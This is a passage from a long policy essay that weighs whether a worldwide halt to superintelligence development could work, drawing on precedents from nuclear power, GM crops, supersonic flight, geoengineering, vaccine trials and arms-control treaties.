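1. Any country that broke the ban could become immensely rich. Governments have failed to get rid of tax havens, although a country gains much less by being one.

2. Computing gets cheaper. Its price has roughly halved every two to three years, so even if a ban raised the price of chips about tenfold, progress in hardware could cancel the increase within a decade.

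3. Training methods improve too, often through small experiments and published ideas. Stopping that would mean policing what people normally regard as free speech.

4. Training an AI of human ability might eventually take only about 10²⁴ FLOP, which cost about $1 million in 2023.

The last number equals MIRI's cap on training, so if Barnett's estimate is right, a developer could one day reach human-level AI without exceeding the cap.

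Nora Belrose, another AI researcher, doubted in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023) that governments would ever agree on a worldwide pause, because each could gain so much by staying out or cheating. She feared that if they did agree, the global government needed to enforce the pause would raise the risk of permanent tyranny. She also argued that a pause in only some countries would send the least cautious researchers to the others.

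Jeffrey Heninger's *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* (AI Impacts, 2023) argues that rules could stifle AI while the rest of the economy keeps growing, as happened with American nuclear power. In 1973 the Atomic Energy Commission expected nuclear power to supply 55.8% of the country's electricity by 2000. Instead, from 1978 until 2023, no new plant was both started and finished. Someone who learned of this in 1978 might have predicted a nuclear war, an economic collapse or a world dictatorship.

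Heninger also disputes that research simply moves abroad, because innovation depends on clusters of skilled people, investors and good institutions, which are hard to rebuild elsewhere. He says that countries still building reactors use types developed before 1970, and that a Chinese experimental reactor cooled by molten salt follows an American one from the 1960s. In his view, stopping new inventions is much easier than stopping the spread of old ones. If AI development paused, money and talent would go to other fields and progress in training methods would slow.

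Part of the disagreement is about the length of the pause. According to Heninger, Barnett accepted that existing institutions might manage a 50-year pause, but not one of 1,000 years. Heninger says most historical pauses have lasted about 50 years, so they offer little evidence about much longer ones. MIRI expects its halt to last decades. Over that period, the nuclear case counts against the claim that a ban needs a police state, because American regulators stopped reactor building by demanding expensive changes and documents, without having to watch ordinary people.

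The nuclear case is much weaker evidence about restraining other countries. The United States never had to stop France or China from building power stations, and international inspectors at civil reactors check only that nobody diverts the fuel to weapons. A Chinese reactor does not endanger Americans the way a Chinese superintelligence might. Heninger's point about clusters is also weakest for China, which already has a strong AI industry. Reactors are also far easier to find than 1,000 networked chips. National slowdowns are good evidence that the United States or China could restrain its own companies, but a worldwide halt would require both to do so, along with some way to deal with everyone else.

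### The return of demand

Congress and the regulator began to loosen the rules long before anyone built again. In 1989 the NRC created a process that let utilities settle more of the requirements before construction. Congress added subsidies in 2005, and by 2008 about a dozen utilities had announced plans to license some 30 reactors, according to Falk. Utilities finished two of those reactors, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, in 2023 and 2024. The owners of another pair in South Carolina spent $9 billion before abandoning them in 2017.

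Vogtle's new reactors cost about $35 billion, more than twice what the builders had promised. Pielke cites an Energy Department review that attributes the overrun to incomplete engineering, late parts, failed tests, and workers without experience after a thirty-year gap in construction. The second reactor cost less than the first, but easier licensing did not quickly restore what the industry had lost.

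The National Center for Energy Analytics' *Financing the Nuclear Future* describes how American electricity use barely grew in the 2000s and 2010s but has risen sharply this decade. AI data centres are one of the main causes. In September 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy the output of the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island for 20 years, so that its owner could reopen it. Google and Amazon signed agreements with developers of small reactors the next month. In October 2025 the US government reached an $80 billion deal with the owners of the reactor maker Westinghouse to build new plants (Reuters, cited in MIT Climate 2026).

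The federal government changed the rules at the same time. A 2024 law cut fees for advanced reactors and required the NRC to stop limiting nuclear power unnecessarily. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the commission to decide on new reactors within 18 months, reconsider its radiation limits and finish rewriting its rules by November 2026. A month later he dismissed one of its commissioners. The commission's staff finished the safety review of a Wyoming reactor designed by Bill Gates's company TerraPower in about 18 months, nine months faster than first planned.

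The announcements of 2008 are a reason to doubt some of the new ones. Vogtle took about a decade to build, so large reactors ordered in 2025 or 2026 were still years from producing power in December 2026. Other governments disagreed about nuclear power. In May 2025, Belgium repealed its law to phase it out, and Taiwan closed its last reactor.

The gap in American reactor orders lasted about thirty years, and the nuclear industry's isolation ended when rich customers, including the companies that a halt to AI would restrain, needed the electricity. Opposition had kept reactors out of favour during decades when few people needed more of them, but a halt to AI would face heavy demand for the technology from the first day. It would also depend on regulators whom a later president could overrule or dismiss, as Trump has shown.

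The nuclear industry came back slowly after restraint ended because its skills had decayed, but AI could advance quickly once a halt ended. Belrose warns that if a pause left chip development alone, chips would be 16 times faster for the same money after ten years and 256 times faster after twenty. Developers could use them to make a sudden leap when the pause ended. MIRI's proposed limits on chip research would make that leap smaller.

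## Modified crops, supersonic airliners and solar geoengineering

The American slowdown in nuclear power left other countries free to build reactors. Limits on genetically modified crops, supersonic airliners and solar geoengineering (cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight away from it) have also been mostly national, although supporters of each technology expected large gains from it.

### Europe's halt on modified crops

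Genetically modified (GM) crops carry genes that scientists have added in a laboratory, often from another species. American farmers began planting them widely in 1996, mainly soya beans that survive a weedkiller and maize that makes its own insecticide. The European Union (EU) also approved a few, but it approved no new ones between October 1998 and May 2004.

The EU halted approvals of GM crops without passing a law to do so. EU governments needed 62 of their 87 weighted votes to approve a crop. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg, which together held 30 votes, said they would block approvals until the EU had rules for labelling and tracing GM food. The European Commission could still have approved crops by itself after a deadlock, as it had done in 1997, but it stopped pushing applications forward. Six countries also banned crops that the EU had already approved.

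Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth led the opposition. Many Europeans were ready to listen, because in 1996 the British government had admitted that "mad cow disease" probably killed people, after years of saying beef was safe. GM soya saved farmers work but offered shoppers no benefit, and by 1999 large supermarkets were taking GM ingredients out of their own-brand products.

The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2003. Its panel ruled in 2006 that the EU had unduly delayed approvals and that the six national bans lacked a proper risk assessment. The panel did not decide whether GM food was safe. The EU had cited a UN treaty on modified organisms, but the panel set it aside because the complaining countries had not ratified it. Trade law in this dispute worked against the side restricting the technology, whereas the Montreal Protocol's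 trade penalties fell on countries that stayed outside its ban.

The ruling changed little on European farms. The EU now imports dozens of GM crops, mostly as animal feed, but its farmers grow only one, an insect-resistant maize, nearly all of it in Spain and Portugal. Since 2015, member countries have been able to ban cultivation without claiming a health or environmental risk, and 19 quickly did so for all or part of their territory.

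### Smuggled soya and Golden Rice

By 2019 farmers in 29 countries were growing GM crops on about 190 million hectares, more than all the farmland in the EU. Most of that land was in the United States, Brazil and Argentina. Courts in Brazil blocked GM soya from the late 1990s, but farmers in the south smuggled in seed from Argentina, where it was legal. The government gave in and let them sell the 2003 harvest, and Congress legalised GM crops in 2005.

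The economists Wilhelm Klümper and Matin Qaim combined 147 studies in 2014 and found that GM crops raised farmers' yields by 22% and profits by 68% on average, with larger gains in poor countries. Europe grows little soya or cotton, so its farmers probably gave up less than those averages suggest. European consumers still got cheap meat from animals that ate imported GM feed.

Europe's caution also affected countries that sold food to it. In 2002, during a famine, Zambia refused GM maize that the United States had offered as aid. Its officials feared the maize would harm people's health and the country's farm exports to Europe.

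Of these cases, the restrictions on Golden Rice may have done the most harm. In 2000 Ingo Potrykus and Peter Beyer reported a rice that makes beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. By a widely used estimate, vitamin A deficiency blinds 250,000 to 500,000 children a year, and about half of them die within a year of going blind. The Philippines approved Golden Rice for planting in 2021, but Greenpeace and a Filipino farmers' group sued, and the Court of Appeals revoked the permit in April 2024.

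The economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated in 2014 that the delay to Golden Rice had cost India about 1.4 million years of healthy life over a decade. They assumed the rice was ready early, but the version announced in 2000 contained very little beta-carotene. A much better one followed in 2005, and breeders then had trouble getting the trait into varieties that yielded well. Opponents also argue that vitamin capsules and a better diet already work. Still, Golden Rice was meant to reach poor farmers free of charge, and it has spent most of its 26 years in trials, permit applications and lawsuits.

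In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that gene-edited plants fell under the GM rules. On 17 June 2026 the European Parliament gave final approval to looser rules for some of them. Plants whose changes could have come from conventional breeding will be treated much like ordinary crops, while plants with larger changes will stay under the GM rules, according to *European Parliament Approves New Rules for Genomic Techniques in Agriculture* (2026) by ISAAA, a group that promotes crop biotechnology. The Brussels Times' *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels* explains that regulators will judge the final plant instead of the process that produced it. OFI Magazine's *European Parliament passes landmark new genomic techniques regulation* reports that a two-year period for working out the details follows publication, so farmers are unlikely to benefit before 2028. Older GM crops remain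 as restricted as before.

### The American supersonic airliner

In 1963 President Kennedy committed the United States to building an airliner larger and faster than Concorde, the supersonic plane that Britain and France had agreed to develop the year before. Boeing won the contract in 1966. The project's worst problem was noise. A plane that flies faster than sound trails a cone of compressed air, and people hear a boom when it passes over them.

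Popular Science's *Supersonic jets want a comeback. But can Americans stand the boom?* describes how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) tested public tolerance of sonic booms in 1964. For six months, aircraft produced eight booms a day over Oklahoma City. Residents made more than 12,000 calls, mostly complaints, and filed over 5,000 damage claims. The share who told a survey that they could live with the booms fell from 91% to 73% during the trial, but the FAA treated the 73% as good news.

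William Shurcliff, a physicist, founded the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom with a few friends in 1967 to oppose the planned American supersonic airliner. Environmental groups joined the campaign, economists doubted that the plane would pay for itself, and atmospheric scientists warned that its exhaust might damage the ozone layer. President Nixon and the plane's other supporters replied that America would fall behind the Europeans and the Soviet Union, which was building its own supersonic airliner, the Tu-144. Congress cut off funding anyway in March 1971, with the Senate voting 51 to 46. The government was paying most of the development costs, so losing that money was enough to end the project. In 1973 the FAA banned civilian supersonic flight over land.

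Other countries went ahead and lost money. Concorde began carrying passengers in 1976 and crossed the Atlantic in about three and a half hours, half the usual time. But only 14 entered service, all with British Airways and Air France, which were state-owned at the time. Concorde carried about 100 people and burned several times as much fuel per passenger as a jumbo jet. British Airways eventually made a profit on its flights, but only because taxpayers had covered nearly all the cost of developing and building the planes. The Soviet Tu-144 carried passengers for about seven months.

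The American ban hurt Concorde by confining it mostly to ocean routes, but it was probably not the main reason the plane failed. Pan Am and TWA gave up their options to buy Concorde in January 1973, three months before the ban took effect, although the FAA had proposed the ban in 1970. The ban also never applied to flights between London and New York, which the Adam Smith Institute's *Supersonic again*, a column in favour of supersonic travel, calls the most lucrative route of all. Yet nobody built a successor, and Concorde retired in 2003.

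### Lifting the ban on booms

In June 2025 President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the ban on overland supersonic flight. A year later the FAA (2026) proposed replacing it with a noise standard. The standard would limit the extra air pressure at the ground to 0.11 pounds per square foot, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). Popular Science puts a Concorde-type boom at about two pounds per square foot (0.014 pounds per square inch), about 18 times the proposed limit.

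A plane can meet this standard by flying only slightly faster than sound. Sound travels at about 760 miles per hour near the ground but about 660 in the cold air where airliners cruise. If a plane's speed over the ground stays below 760, its boom bends upwards in the warmer air below and never reaches the surface. In still air, a plane could therefore fly about 15% faster than sound, and about a third faster than an ordinary airliner, without anyone below hearing a boom.

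The start-up Boom Supersonic flew a small test plane in this way in early 2025. New Atlas' *Concorde's heir fires up its engine core* (2026) reports that the company has 130 orders and pre-orders for an airliner, but the established engine makers declined to supply an engine for it. Boom first ran the core of its own engine in November 2026, and has been trying to pay for the work by selling turbines to AI data centres. The airliner would still cause a sonic boom at its planned cruising speed of 1,100 miles per hour, so it would have to slow down over land.

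Despite many announcements, the ban on supersonic flight over land had not been lifted as of November 2026. *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026), from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, reports that the FAA must set final noise standards by June 2027 and that a bill to lift the ban is before Congress. *Popular Science* objects that the FAA made its proposal before anyone had tested how communities would react to the new planes.

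### How opponents stopped an experiment in the sky

The eruption of Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines in 1991 put about 15 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere and cooled the world by roughly half a degree for two years. The most discussed form of solar geoengineering would copy this effect by using aircraft to spread reflective particles. *Planetary Power* (Lazard, 2026) says the cooling could start within months, but that nobody can predict precisely how rainfall would change in each region.

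For decades most climate scientists avoided studying solar geoengineering. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) reports that researchers published only one or two papers a year on it until 2006, when Paul Crutzen, who had won a Nobel Prize for his work on the ozone layer, argued that it deserved study. By 2009 they were publishing more than 50 a year. Opposition then shifted to experiments.

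The best-known solar geoengineering experiment was Harvard's SCoPEx, which would have released a kilogram or two of mineral dust from a balloon and measured how it behaved. No law forbade the experiment, and the team planned a flight over northern Sweden in June 2021 to test the equipment without releasing any particles. The Saami Council, which represents Indigenous people in Scandinavia, objected, and the Swedish Space Corporation called off the flight (The Harvard Crimson, *SEAS Sun Blocking Test Flight Postponed*, 2021). The team suspended its work in 2023, and its leader, Frank Keutsch, dropped the experiment in March 2024 (Salata Institute, *An Update on SCoPEx*).

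Few binding rules on solar geoengineering exist even now. In 2010 the members of the UN's biodiversity convention called for a moratorium on large-scale geoengineering, but their decision isn't legally binding and the United States is not a member. Lazard counts two proposed resolutions on geoengineering at the UN Environment Assembly, neither of which passed. Mexico announced in January 2023 that it would prohibit solar geoengineering experiments, after the American start-up Make Sunsets launched balloons containing sulphur dioxide there without permission. Semarnat's announcement, *Experimentation with solar geoengineering will not be allowed in Mexico* (2023), did not name a law that would prohibit the experiments.

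American states have gone further, often because of a false belief that aircraft are secretly spraying chemicals. Tennessee banned geoengineering in 2024, and Florida and Louisiana followed in 2025. Florida made it a crime, with fines of up to $100,000. Hester and Segall (2026), in *The Case Against Blanket Bans*, count 133 such bills in 38 states since 2023 and argue that states should issue permits instead. They say that nobody had ever practised the banned activity in Florida, so the state did not have to give up anything it already had.

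### Who would gain from cooling the planet

AI Impacts estimates that geoengineering would cost $1 billion to $10 billion a year and bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century. But those benefits would be spread across the whole world, and it estimates much smaller benefits for the actors who might pay for it.

| Who might pay | Expected gain | Obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| A worldwide group of countries | Most of the $1–10 trillion a year | Agreeing on something so controversial |
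| One large country | About $10 billion a year | Too little research to know the risks |
| A coastal city | Less than from building its own flood defences | Levees cost the same or less |
| An oil company | Little, if anything | A backlash in its main markets |

The figure for a large country is a rough guess based on what governments already spend on climate policy, and they may be spending far less than warming will cost them. The figure in the trillions is also uncertain, because AI Impacts assumes that the risks of geoengineering are much smaller than those of continued warming. In September 2026, the UN Environment Programme concluded that current evidence does not support solar geoengineering as a viable response to climate change (Mathur, 2026, *Why blocking sunlight to cool Earth is becoming a global policy concern*). Stopping abruptly after years of use would bring rapid warming.

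Governments have lost little so far by not cooling the planet, because they could start later and see results quickly, but they have missed out on research. AI Impacts points out that opponents block experiments because nobody has shown geoengineering to be safe, and that nobody can show this without experiments.

This restraint is weakening. More than 250 people met in Reykjavik in October 2026 to discuss intervening in the climate, a meeting that Heatmap's *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) describes as a hesitant coming-out for the field. Mathur reports that a British government agency has committed £56.8 million to research that may include small outdoor experiments. Make Sunsets sells "cooling credits", though by the spring of 2025 it had released only about a tenth of a tonne of sulphur dioxide, 150 million times less than Pinatubo. Stardust, a US-Israeli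 company, is a more serious prospect, having raised tens of millions of dollars and planning to sell its patented technology to governments, according to Centre for Future Generations' *From moratorium to mandate*.

Unlike a GM crop, geoengineering by one country would change the weather in others, and governments have begun to treat it as a security issue. In April 2026 EU ministers called for a moratorium on its use, and by October the EU was offering €35 million for research on detecting it and tracing who was responsible. Lazard finds that states and companies increasingly seem to want a strategic edge.

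In a recent role-play at Queen Mary University of London, scientists, military officers and former officials played governments, companies and campaigners negotiating rules for geoengineering. Chip's *Chcieli przetestować sposób na ochłodzenie Ziemi. W symulacjach doprowadziło to do wojny* (2026), a Polish report based on an article in Wired, says that the American and Chinese teams refused any rule that might limit their own research or help the other. Reports of suspicious flights set off accusations, some of them unfounded, and the players never reached an agreement. People in a role-play risk nothing by walking out, so this is weak evidence about real governments. But the teams failed over problems that a halt to superintelligence would also face.

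### Vaccine trials that ethics boards discouraged

In a human challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Such trials are legal in many countries, and researchers ran at least 60 between 1970 and 2018. But the first for Covid-19 began in Britain in early 2021, after regulators had authorised several vaccines. Ethics boards, which must approve medical research on people, were wary of infecting anyone with a disease that had no reliable cure. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* argues that a board takes the blame if volunteers die but gets little credit if a vaccine arrives sooner. It suggests that challenge trials might have brought the vaccines forward by more than a month and saved many thousands of lives. That is uncertain, because researchers first had to grow a suitable strain and find a safe dose, and trials on young volunteers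 could not show how well a vaccine protected older people. Vaccine companies also had little to gain from defying the boards, and would have risked their standing with doctors and regulators.

### Why national limits were enough, until they were reversed

Opponents of these technologies often won by blocking a single step developers could not avoid. Five governments withheld their votes on GM crops, Congress denied Boeing money for its supersonic airliner, and a Swedish company refused Harvard a launch site for its geoengineering experiment. AI Impacts concludes that a small group can stop an individual project and that a scientific community can keep a whole field off limits while it is new. It doubts that this would work for AI, which already has a large body of research and many people who have built their careers on it.

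Most of these limits were national, which was possible because one country's progress did not endanger another. Argentine soya, for example, posed no threat to France, which bought it. Congress took the United States out of the race to build a supersonic airliner despite supporters' warnings about foreign rivals, but the country risked only sales and prestige. A government that expected a rival's superintelligence to bring military dominance, or human extinction, could not let the rival go ahead so easily. Of these technologies, only geoengineering has similar effects across borders, and it is the one over which governments have started to suspect each other.

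Many of the limits did not last. Brazil legalised GM soya because its farmers were already growing it, and Europe made an exception for gene editing once it could make changes that breeders could have made anyway. The FAA is preparing to lift its ban on supersonic flight because planes can now avoid the sonic boom, and because a president wanted American companies to lead. A halt to superintelligence is also meant to be lifted once researchers can build it safely, but governments might end it sooner for some other reason, as Brazil did.

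AI Impacts raises two further doubts about applying these cases to AI. First, the companies and governments involved could often capture only a small part of a technology's benefits, so they may not have been very tempted to pursue it, whereas AI companies expect to earn a great deal. Second, the harm from most earlier technologies, such as ozone-depleting chemicals, grew with the amount in use, so a partly successful limit was still worth having, but that may not be true of AI.

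## How many technologies have been held back, and how to count them

Anyone can pick past cases to suit a conclusion. A supporter of a halt can cite the Montreal Protocol and the 1963 test ban, and a sceptic can answer with the Soviet germ-weapons programme and the failed controls on encryption. To find a base rate, researchers have to gather the cases before deciding what they show.

### Two lists of restraint

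Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar who works on AI governance, has compiled about 160 candidate cases in which people delayed, limited or abandoned a technology. His *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) describes a sample. Some delays were unplanned. People had been weaving for about five thousand years before the flying shuttle appeared in 1733, and English investors ignored mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. Other cases are projects that governments dropped. Edward Teller, who helped invent the hydrogen bomb, planned a 10-gigaton one, about 670,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, but nobody built it. The Soviet Union cancelled an early national computer network. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up weapons that would have spread radioactive dust, although an attempt to ban them by treaty had failed.

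Maas finds that states held technologies back for many reasons. Sometimes officials thought a technology would not work, would cost too much or would duplicate something they already had. Sometimes a project ended because of political instability, rivalry between agencies or diplomatic bargaining. He credits real concern about risks, treaty commitments, reputation or public pressure in only a few cases. He still concludes that states have held back more often than one would expect from their interests. But he doubts that AI will follow the pattern, because it brings gains at every stage of development, no single institution controls it, and the public is less hostile to it than to some of the technologies on his list.

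The research group AI Impacts uses a much narrower test. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which someone gave up a technology because of harms that would mostly fall on others, even though they could have expected to gain a lot from it. Nixon's renunciation of germ weapons would probably fail this test, since his advisers thought the weapons were of little use to the United States.

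AI Impacts has investigated three cases that pass the test: geoengineering, nuclear power and vaccine challenge trials. In all three, the resistance came from scientists, campaigners, local residents or ethics boards, not from a treaty. The group guesses that, for Covid-19 alone, doing without challenge trials lost the world $1 trillion to $10 trillion and 100,000 to 1 million lives. That guess depends on how much sooner the vaccines would have arrived with the trials.

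The two lists can classify the same project differently. Excalibur was an American plan to shoot down missiles with a laser powered by a nuclear explosion. Maas includes it among the projects the United States dropped over risks and treaty commitments. AI Impacts puts it in a separate group, for cases where people passed up a gain for some other reason.

Neither list gives a success rate, because both count cases of restraint but not the times when people went ahead with a technology. Maas's 160 cases would be more than half of the total if people had seriously considered 300 comparable technologies, but under 2% if they had considered 10,000.

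### Missing cases and doubtful ones

Maas thinks his list is too short. A weapon that nobody builds may leave only a few papers in an archive, some of them secret, while a weapon that reaches an army appears in histories of the period. People also tend to assume afterwards that an abandoned project could never have worked. Historians of technology study how technologies rise and neglect how they fall, which *Technologies in Decline*, a volume of case studies, calls an "innovation bias".

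The list also includes cases that may not be restraint at all. Maas suggests that early electric cars lost to petrol cars partly because buyers saw petrol cars as more masculine. Some readers objected that the batteries were too poor, and that the energy batteries store per kilogram rose about fivefold between 1990 and 2020 alone. Others replied that culture and engineering are hard to separate, since people saw electric cars as feminine partly because they made shorter journeys and needed no hand crank. But short range is a defect in the product, so this reply supports much of the objection. Maas also lists Project Westford, an American scheme to bounce radio signals off half a billion copper needles in orbit. The United States put the needles up in 1963, then lost interest because communications satellites worked better.

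One remedy is to count only cases in which well-informed people with enough money wanted to go ahead and believed they could. That would remove the flying shuttle and probably the electric car. The list would still be incomplete, because it would miss projects that left no papers.

Even when a technology really was held back, the causes are hard to measure. *Efficacy of AI Activism*, a forum post that looks for precedents for protests against AI, estimates how much protests influenced several decisions.

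| Decision | Estimated influence of protest |
|---|---|
| Harvard's cancelled geoengineering experiment | 30–60% |
| Germany's closure of its reactors | 10–30% |
| National bans on CFCs in the late 1970s | 5–25% |
| Stricter international ozone rules from 1990 | 1–10% |

These are one post's judgements, and the ranges are wide.

### Whether technology follows a fixed course

The founders of Mechanize, a firm that wants to automate jobs, think examples of restraint show little about what people can control. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that humanity will develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order" whatever anyone chooses. They say physics limits what is possible, economic incentives determine what people build, and bans can delay a technology but can't prevent it.

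Their main evidence is simultaneous invention. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to smelt aluminium. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany each ran a jet engine in the spring of 1937. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. The sociologist Robert Merton considered this the normal pattern in science and thought discoveries made only once were the ones that needed explaining. Barnett and colleagues add that enough computing power to train GPT-4 became available only around 2020, and OpenAI trained the model two years later.

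They also point to societies that developed separately. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, he found a people with irrigated farms, street grids, currency, tax officials and a standing army, much like those in Spain.

This is good evidence for the modest claim that inventions tend to come soon after they become possible, if people want them. It is much weaker evidence about bans, because nobody was trying to stop Hall or Héroult. It also has the opposite bias to Maas's list, because a collection of simultaneous inventions includes only things that people invented, so it can't show how many possible inventions nobody pursued.

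Barnett and colleagues respond to the best-known counterexamples, nuclear power and human cloning. They say nuclear power was easy to restrict because coal and gas do the same job, and that human cloning would take decades or centuries to give a country any advantage and has been possible for only about one generation. They think a fairer test is a technology with no substitute, such as nuclear weapons, which several countries built despite international efforts to stop them. They also mention the printing press, which Catholic monarchs failed to control, and textile machinery, whose designs smugglers took out of Britain despite an export ban.

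Luke Drago, co-founder of the start-up Workshop Labs, replied in *Technocalvinism* in defence of the view that technology can be steered. The Aztecs, he notes, put wheels on toys but never used them for transport. The usual explanation is that they had no animals to pull carts, but Drago answers that people could have pushed them, and that the Incas had llamas and still did without wheels. The Romans had a durable concrete, and later builders lost the recipe for well over a thousand years. These cases weaken the claim that every society develops technologies in roughly the same order. They do less to weaken the claim that useful technologies eventually spread, since wheeled transport is now common in Mexico.

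Drago objects that no evidence could refute the determinist's claim. If a society develops a technology, the determinist says it was bound to, and if it doesn't, he says the technology gave no decisive advantage or that more time must pass. Drago also notes that Barnett and colleagues first say that inventions follow almost automatically, then retreat to the narrower claim that bans fail when a technology offers quick and overwhelming advantages. The narrower claim can be tested, at least in principle, but only if someone judges the size of the advantage before knowing whether the technology was built.

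Nuclear weapons, which Barnett and colleagues use as a test case, give a mixed result. By Maas's count, governments undertook or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. Barnett and colleagues could reply that American protection gave countries such as West Germany and Japan a substitute for the bomb. But if substitutes include promises of protection as well as products, governments have more ways to reduce the temptation to build a technology than the essay allows.

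Drago's favourite example is renewable energy. Governments subsidised solar and wind power when they were too expensive to compete with fossil fuels, and both later became cheap enough to do so. This is good evidence that public money can change the order in which technologies arrive. It supports building a different kind of AI more than it supports a halt, because governments promoted an alternative and mostly left coal legal.

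In the Mechanize essay, Barnett and colleagues concede that societies can delay a technology, which may be the essay's most important point for a halt. The halt in MIRI's draft is also a delay, though it would last decades and bind every country. In 2023 Barnett argued that legal limits might delay advanced AI by more than ten years. So the disagreement is partly over how long a delay can last, and the examples in the essay can't settle that. Mechanize's founders also have an interest in the answer, since their essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs.

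### Whether treaties achieve their aims

Treaties are easier to count than technologies because governments write them down. Countries have signed more than 250,000. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) reviews 224 studies that measured the effects of treaties, and combines the 82 of higher quality in one analysis. In that analysis, only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, the sea or security had no measurable effect.

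*Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for governments by two of the researchers, Poirier and Hoffman, reports that enforcement was the only design feature that seemed to help treaties outside trade and finance. Enforcement here means penalties such as financial sanctions or expulsion from the treaty's bodies. Complaint, oversight and transparency procedures made no measurable difference. Treaties negotiated by more countries tended to have less effect, perhaps because negotiators water down a text until everyone can accept it. Studies that measured a treaty's effects at signing found larger effects than studies that waited until it was law, which suggests that the process of agreeing matters as well as the legal obligation.

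A few treaties were associated with harm. On average, countries that joined the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child did worse on human rights afterwards and had more child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suspect that repressive governments sign such treaties for the diplomatic credit and then face no penalty for ignoring them.

These results are evidence against the view that a treaty would work by itself, but three features of the study limit what it can show about a halt.

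1. The researchers included only treaties among more than two countries. That leaves out the American and Soviet missile treaties, which are closer to MIRI's plan than most of the treaties in the study.

2. To compare outcomes as different as pollution and child labour, the researchers converted each result to a Z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its margin of uncertainty (the standard error). An effect of 5% with a standard error of 1% gets a score of 5, and an effect of 20% with a standard error of 10% gets a score of 2. A high score therefore means a clear effect, which need not be a large one.

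3. A treaty that every country joins has no outsiders to compare with its members. This makes success like the Montreal Protocol's hard to measure.

Governments accept penalties more readily when they already intend to comply, so the finding on enforcement may also partly reflect that intention rather than the effect of penalties. Even so, Poirier and Hoffman's advice that new treaties outside trade and finance are rarely worth the effort without enforcement fits the germ-weapons ban, which had almost no enforcement.

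### Why rivals seldom agree to limit arms

Such a study includes only treaties that governments managed to agree on. A count of attempts should also include the agreements that never happened. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) notes that the world spent about 2.2% of its output on armed forces in 2016. It examines why two rivals rarely agree to spend less, even though they could both save money and keep the same balance of power.

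Coe and Vaynman think fear of cheating only partly explains why arms control is rare, because a state can always prove its good faith by letting inspectors in. But inspectors also see other things, so an agreement has to be transparent enough to reveal cheating without showing the other side how to win a war.

They set this out in a mathematical model in which one state might secretly arm while a rival watches. Leaving out the discount on future gains, the first state will keep the agreement if

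(λ + p × (1 − λ)) × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret programme succeeds in a given year, and p is the chance that the rival detects a programme that has not yet succeeded. S is the reward for keeping the agreement, which a cheat loses once the rival finds out. G is the weapon's value to the cheat, and k is the cost of a year's work on it. The left side is the expected loss from cheating and the right side is the expected gain.

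Suppose that λ is 10%, k is 1 and S is 10. The rival then needs at least a 33% chance of catching a programme each year if the weapon is worth 50, and at least 89% if it is worth 100. If inspections good enough to catch more than 60% of programmes would also reveal the state's military weaknesses, the two countries could agree to ban the weapon worth 50 but not the one worth 100. For the same reason, a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less checking than a limit of zero, since a few hidden bombs matter far less to a country that already faces a hundred.

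Coe and Vaynman test the idea on three periods. After the 1991 Gulf War, Saddam Hussein obstructed inspectors even though Iraq had suspended its forbidden weapons programmes by 1996. The office that hid those programmes also guarded Saddam, and the CIA had reportedly used inspection visits to contact people plotting against him. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspection of its land and air forces because it did not want France to see what a minister called "the bareness of the cupboard". Governments could agree to limit battleships because spies could see them being built.

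The third period is the Cold War. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspecting Soviet missile sites at any time or place, then realised it could not accept such visits itself. The INF Treaty became possible after American officials proposed inspecting a single missile factory on each side, with a sensor that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of other missiles. By then, Soviet leaders had also decided that their generals were using secrecy mainly to hide incompetence.

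The arms races in these three periods account for almost 40% of all military spending in the past two centuries. That shows the problem has been important, but it doesn't measure how often attempted agreements failed. The cases also rely on what officials said about inspections, and officials who dislike an agreement for other reasons may use secrecy as an excuse. In a later book, Vaynman argues that a change of leader or domestic unrest can also open the way to agreement, according to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*. Mikhail Gorbachev's rise to power in 1985, two years before the INF Treaty, fits that argument.

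Coe and Vaynman mention that the great powers of the 1920s could have avoided the problem by banning all motor vehicles, civilian and military. Nobody would then have had to inspect army bases to tell lorries from military transport, but the ban would also have meant giving up lorries. MIRI's cap on training computation takes the same approach, covering both commercial and military models. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, describe the general dilemma of states that want to limit a military technology without losing its valuable civilian uses.

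### Ten attempts and four success rates

The success rate depends first on what counts as one case. Ten countries, including South Africa, have built nuclear weapons. Maas gives a range of 31 to 38 national programmes, so if each programme is a case, about 70% ended without a bomb. If the whole world is one case, the single attempt to stop the spread of nuclear weapons after 1968 failed, because more countries now have them.

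The rate also depends on what counts as success. Ten well-known attempts at international limits are the Washington Naval Treaty, the Geneva Protocol, the Baruch Plan, the 1963 partial test ban, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, the INF Treaty, the Montreal Protocol, the Chemical Weapons Convention and the 1996 comprehensive test ban.

| Rule for success | Successes out of ten |
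|---|---|
| Governments adopted an agreement | 9 |
| The agreement is in force today | 6 |
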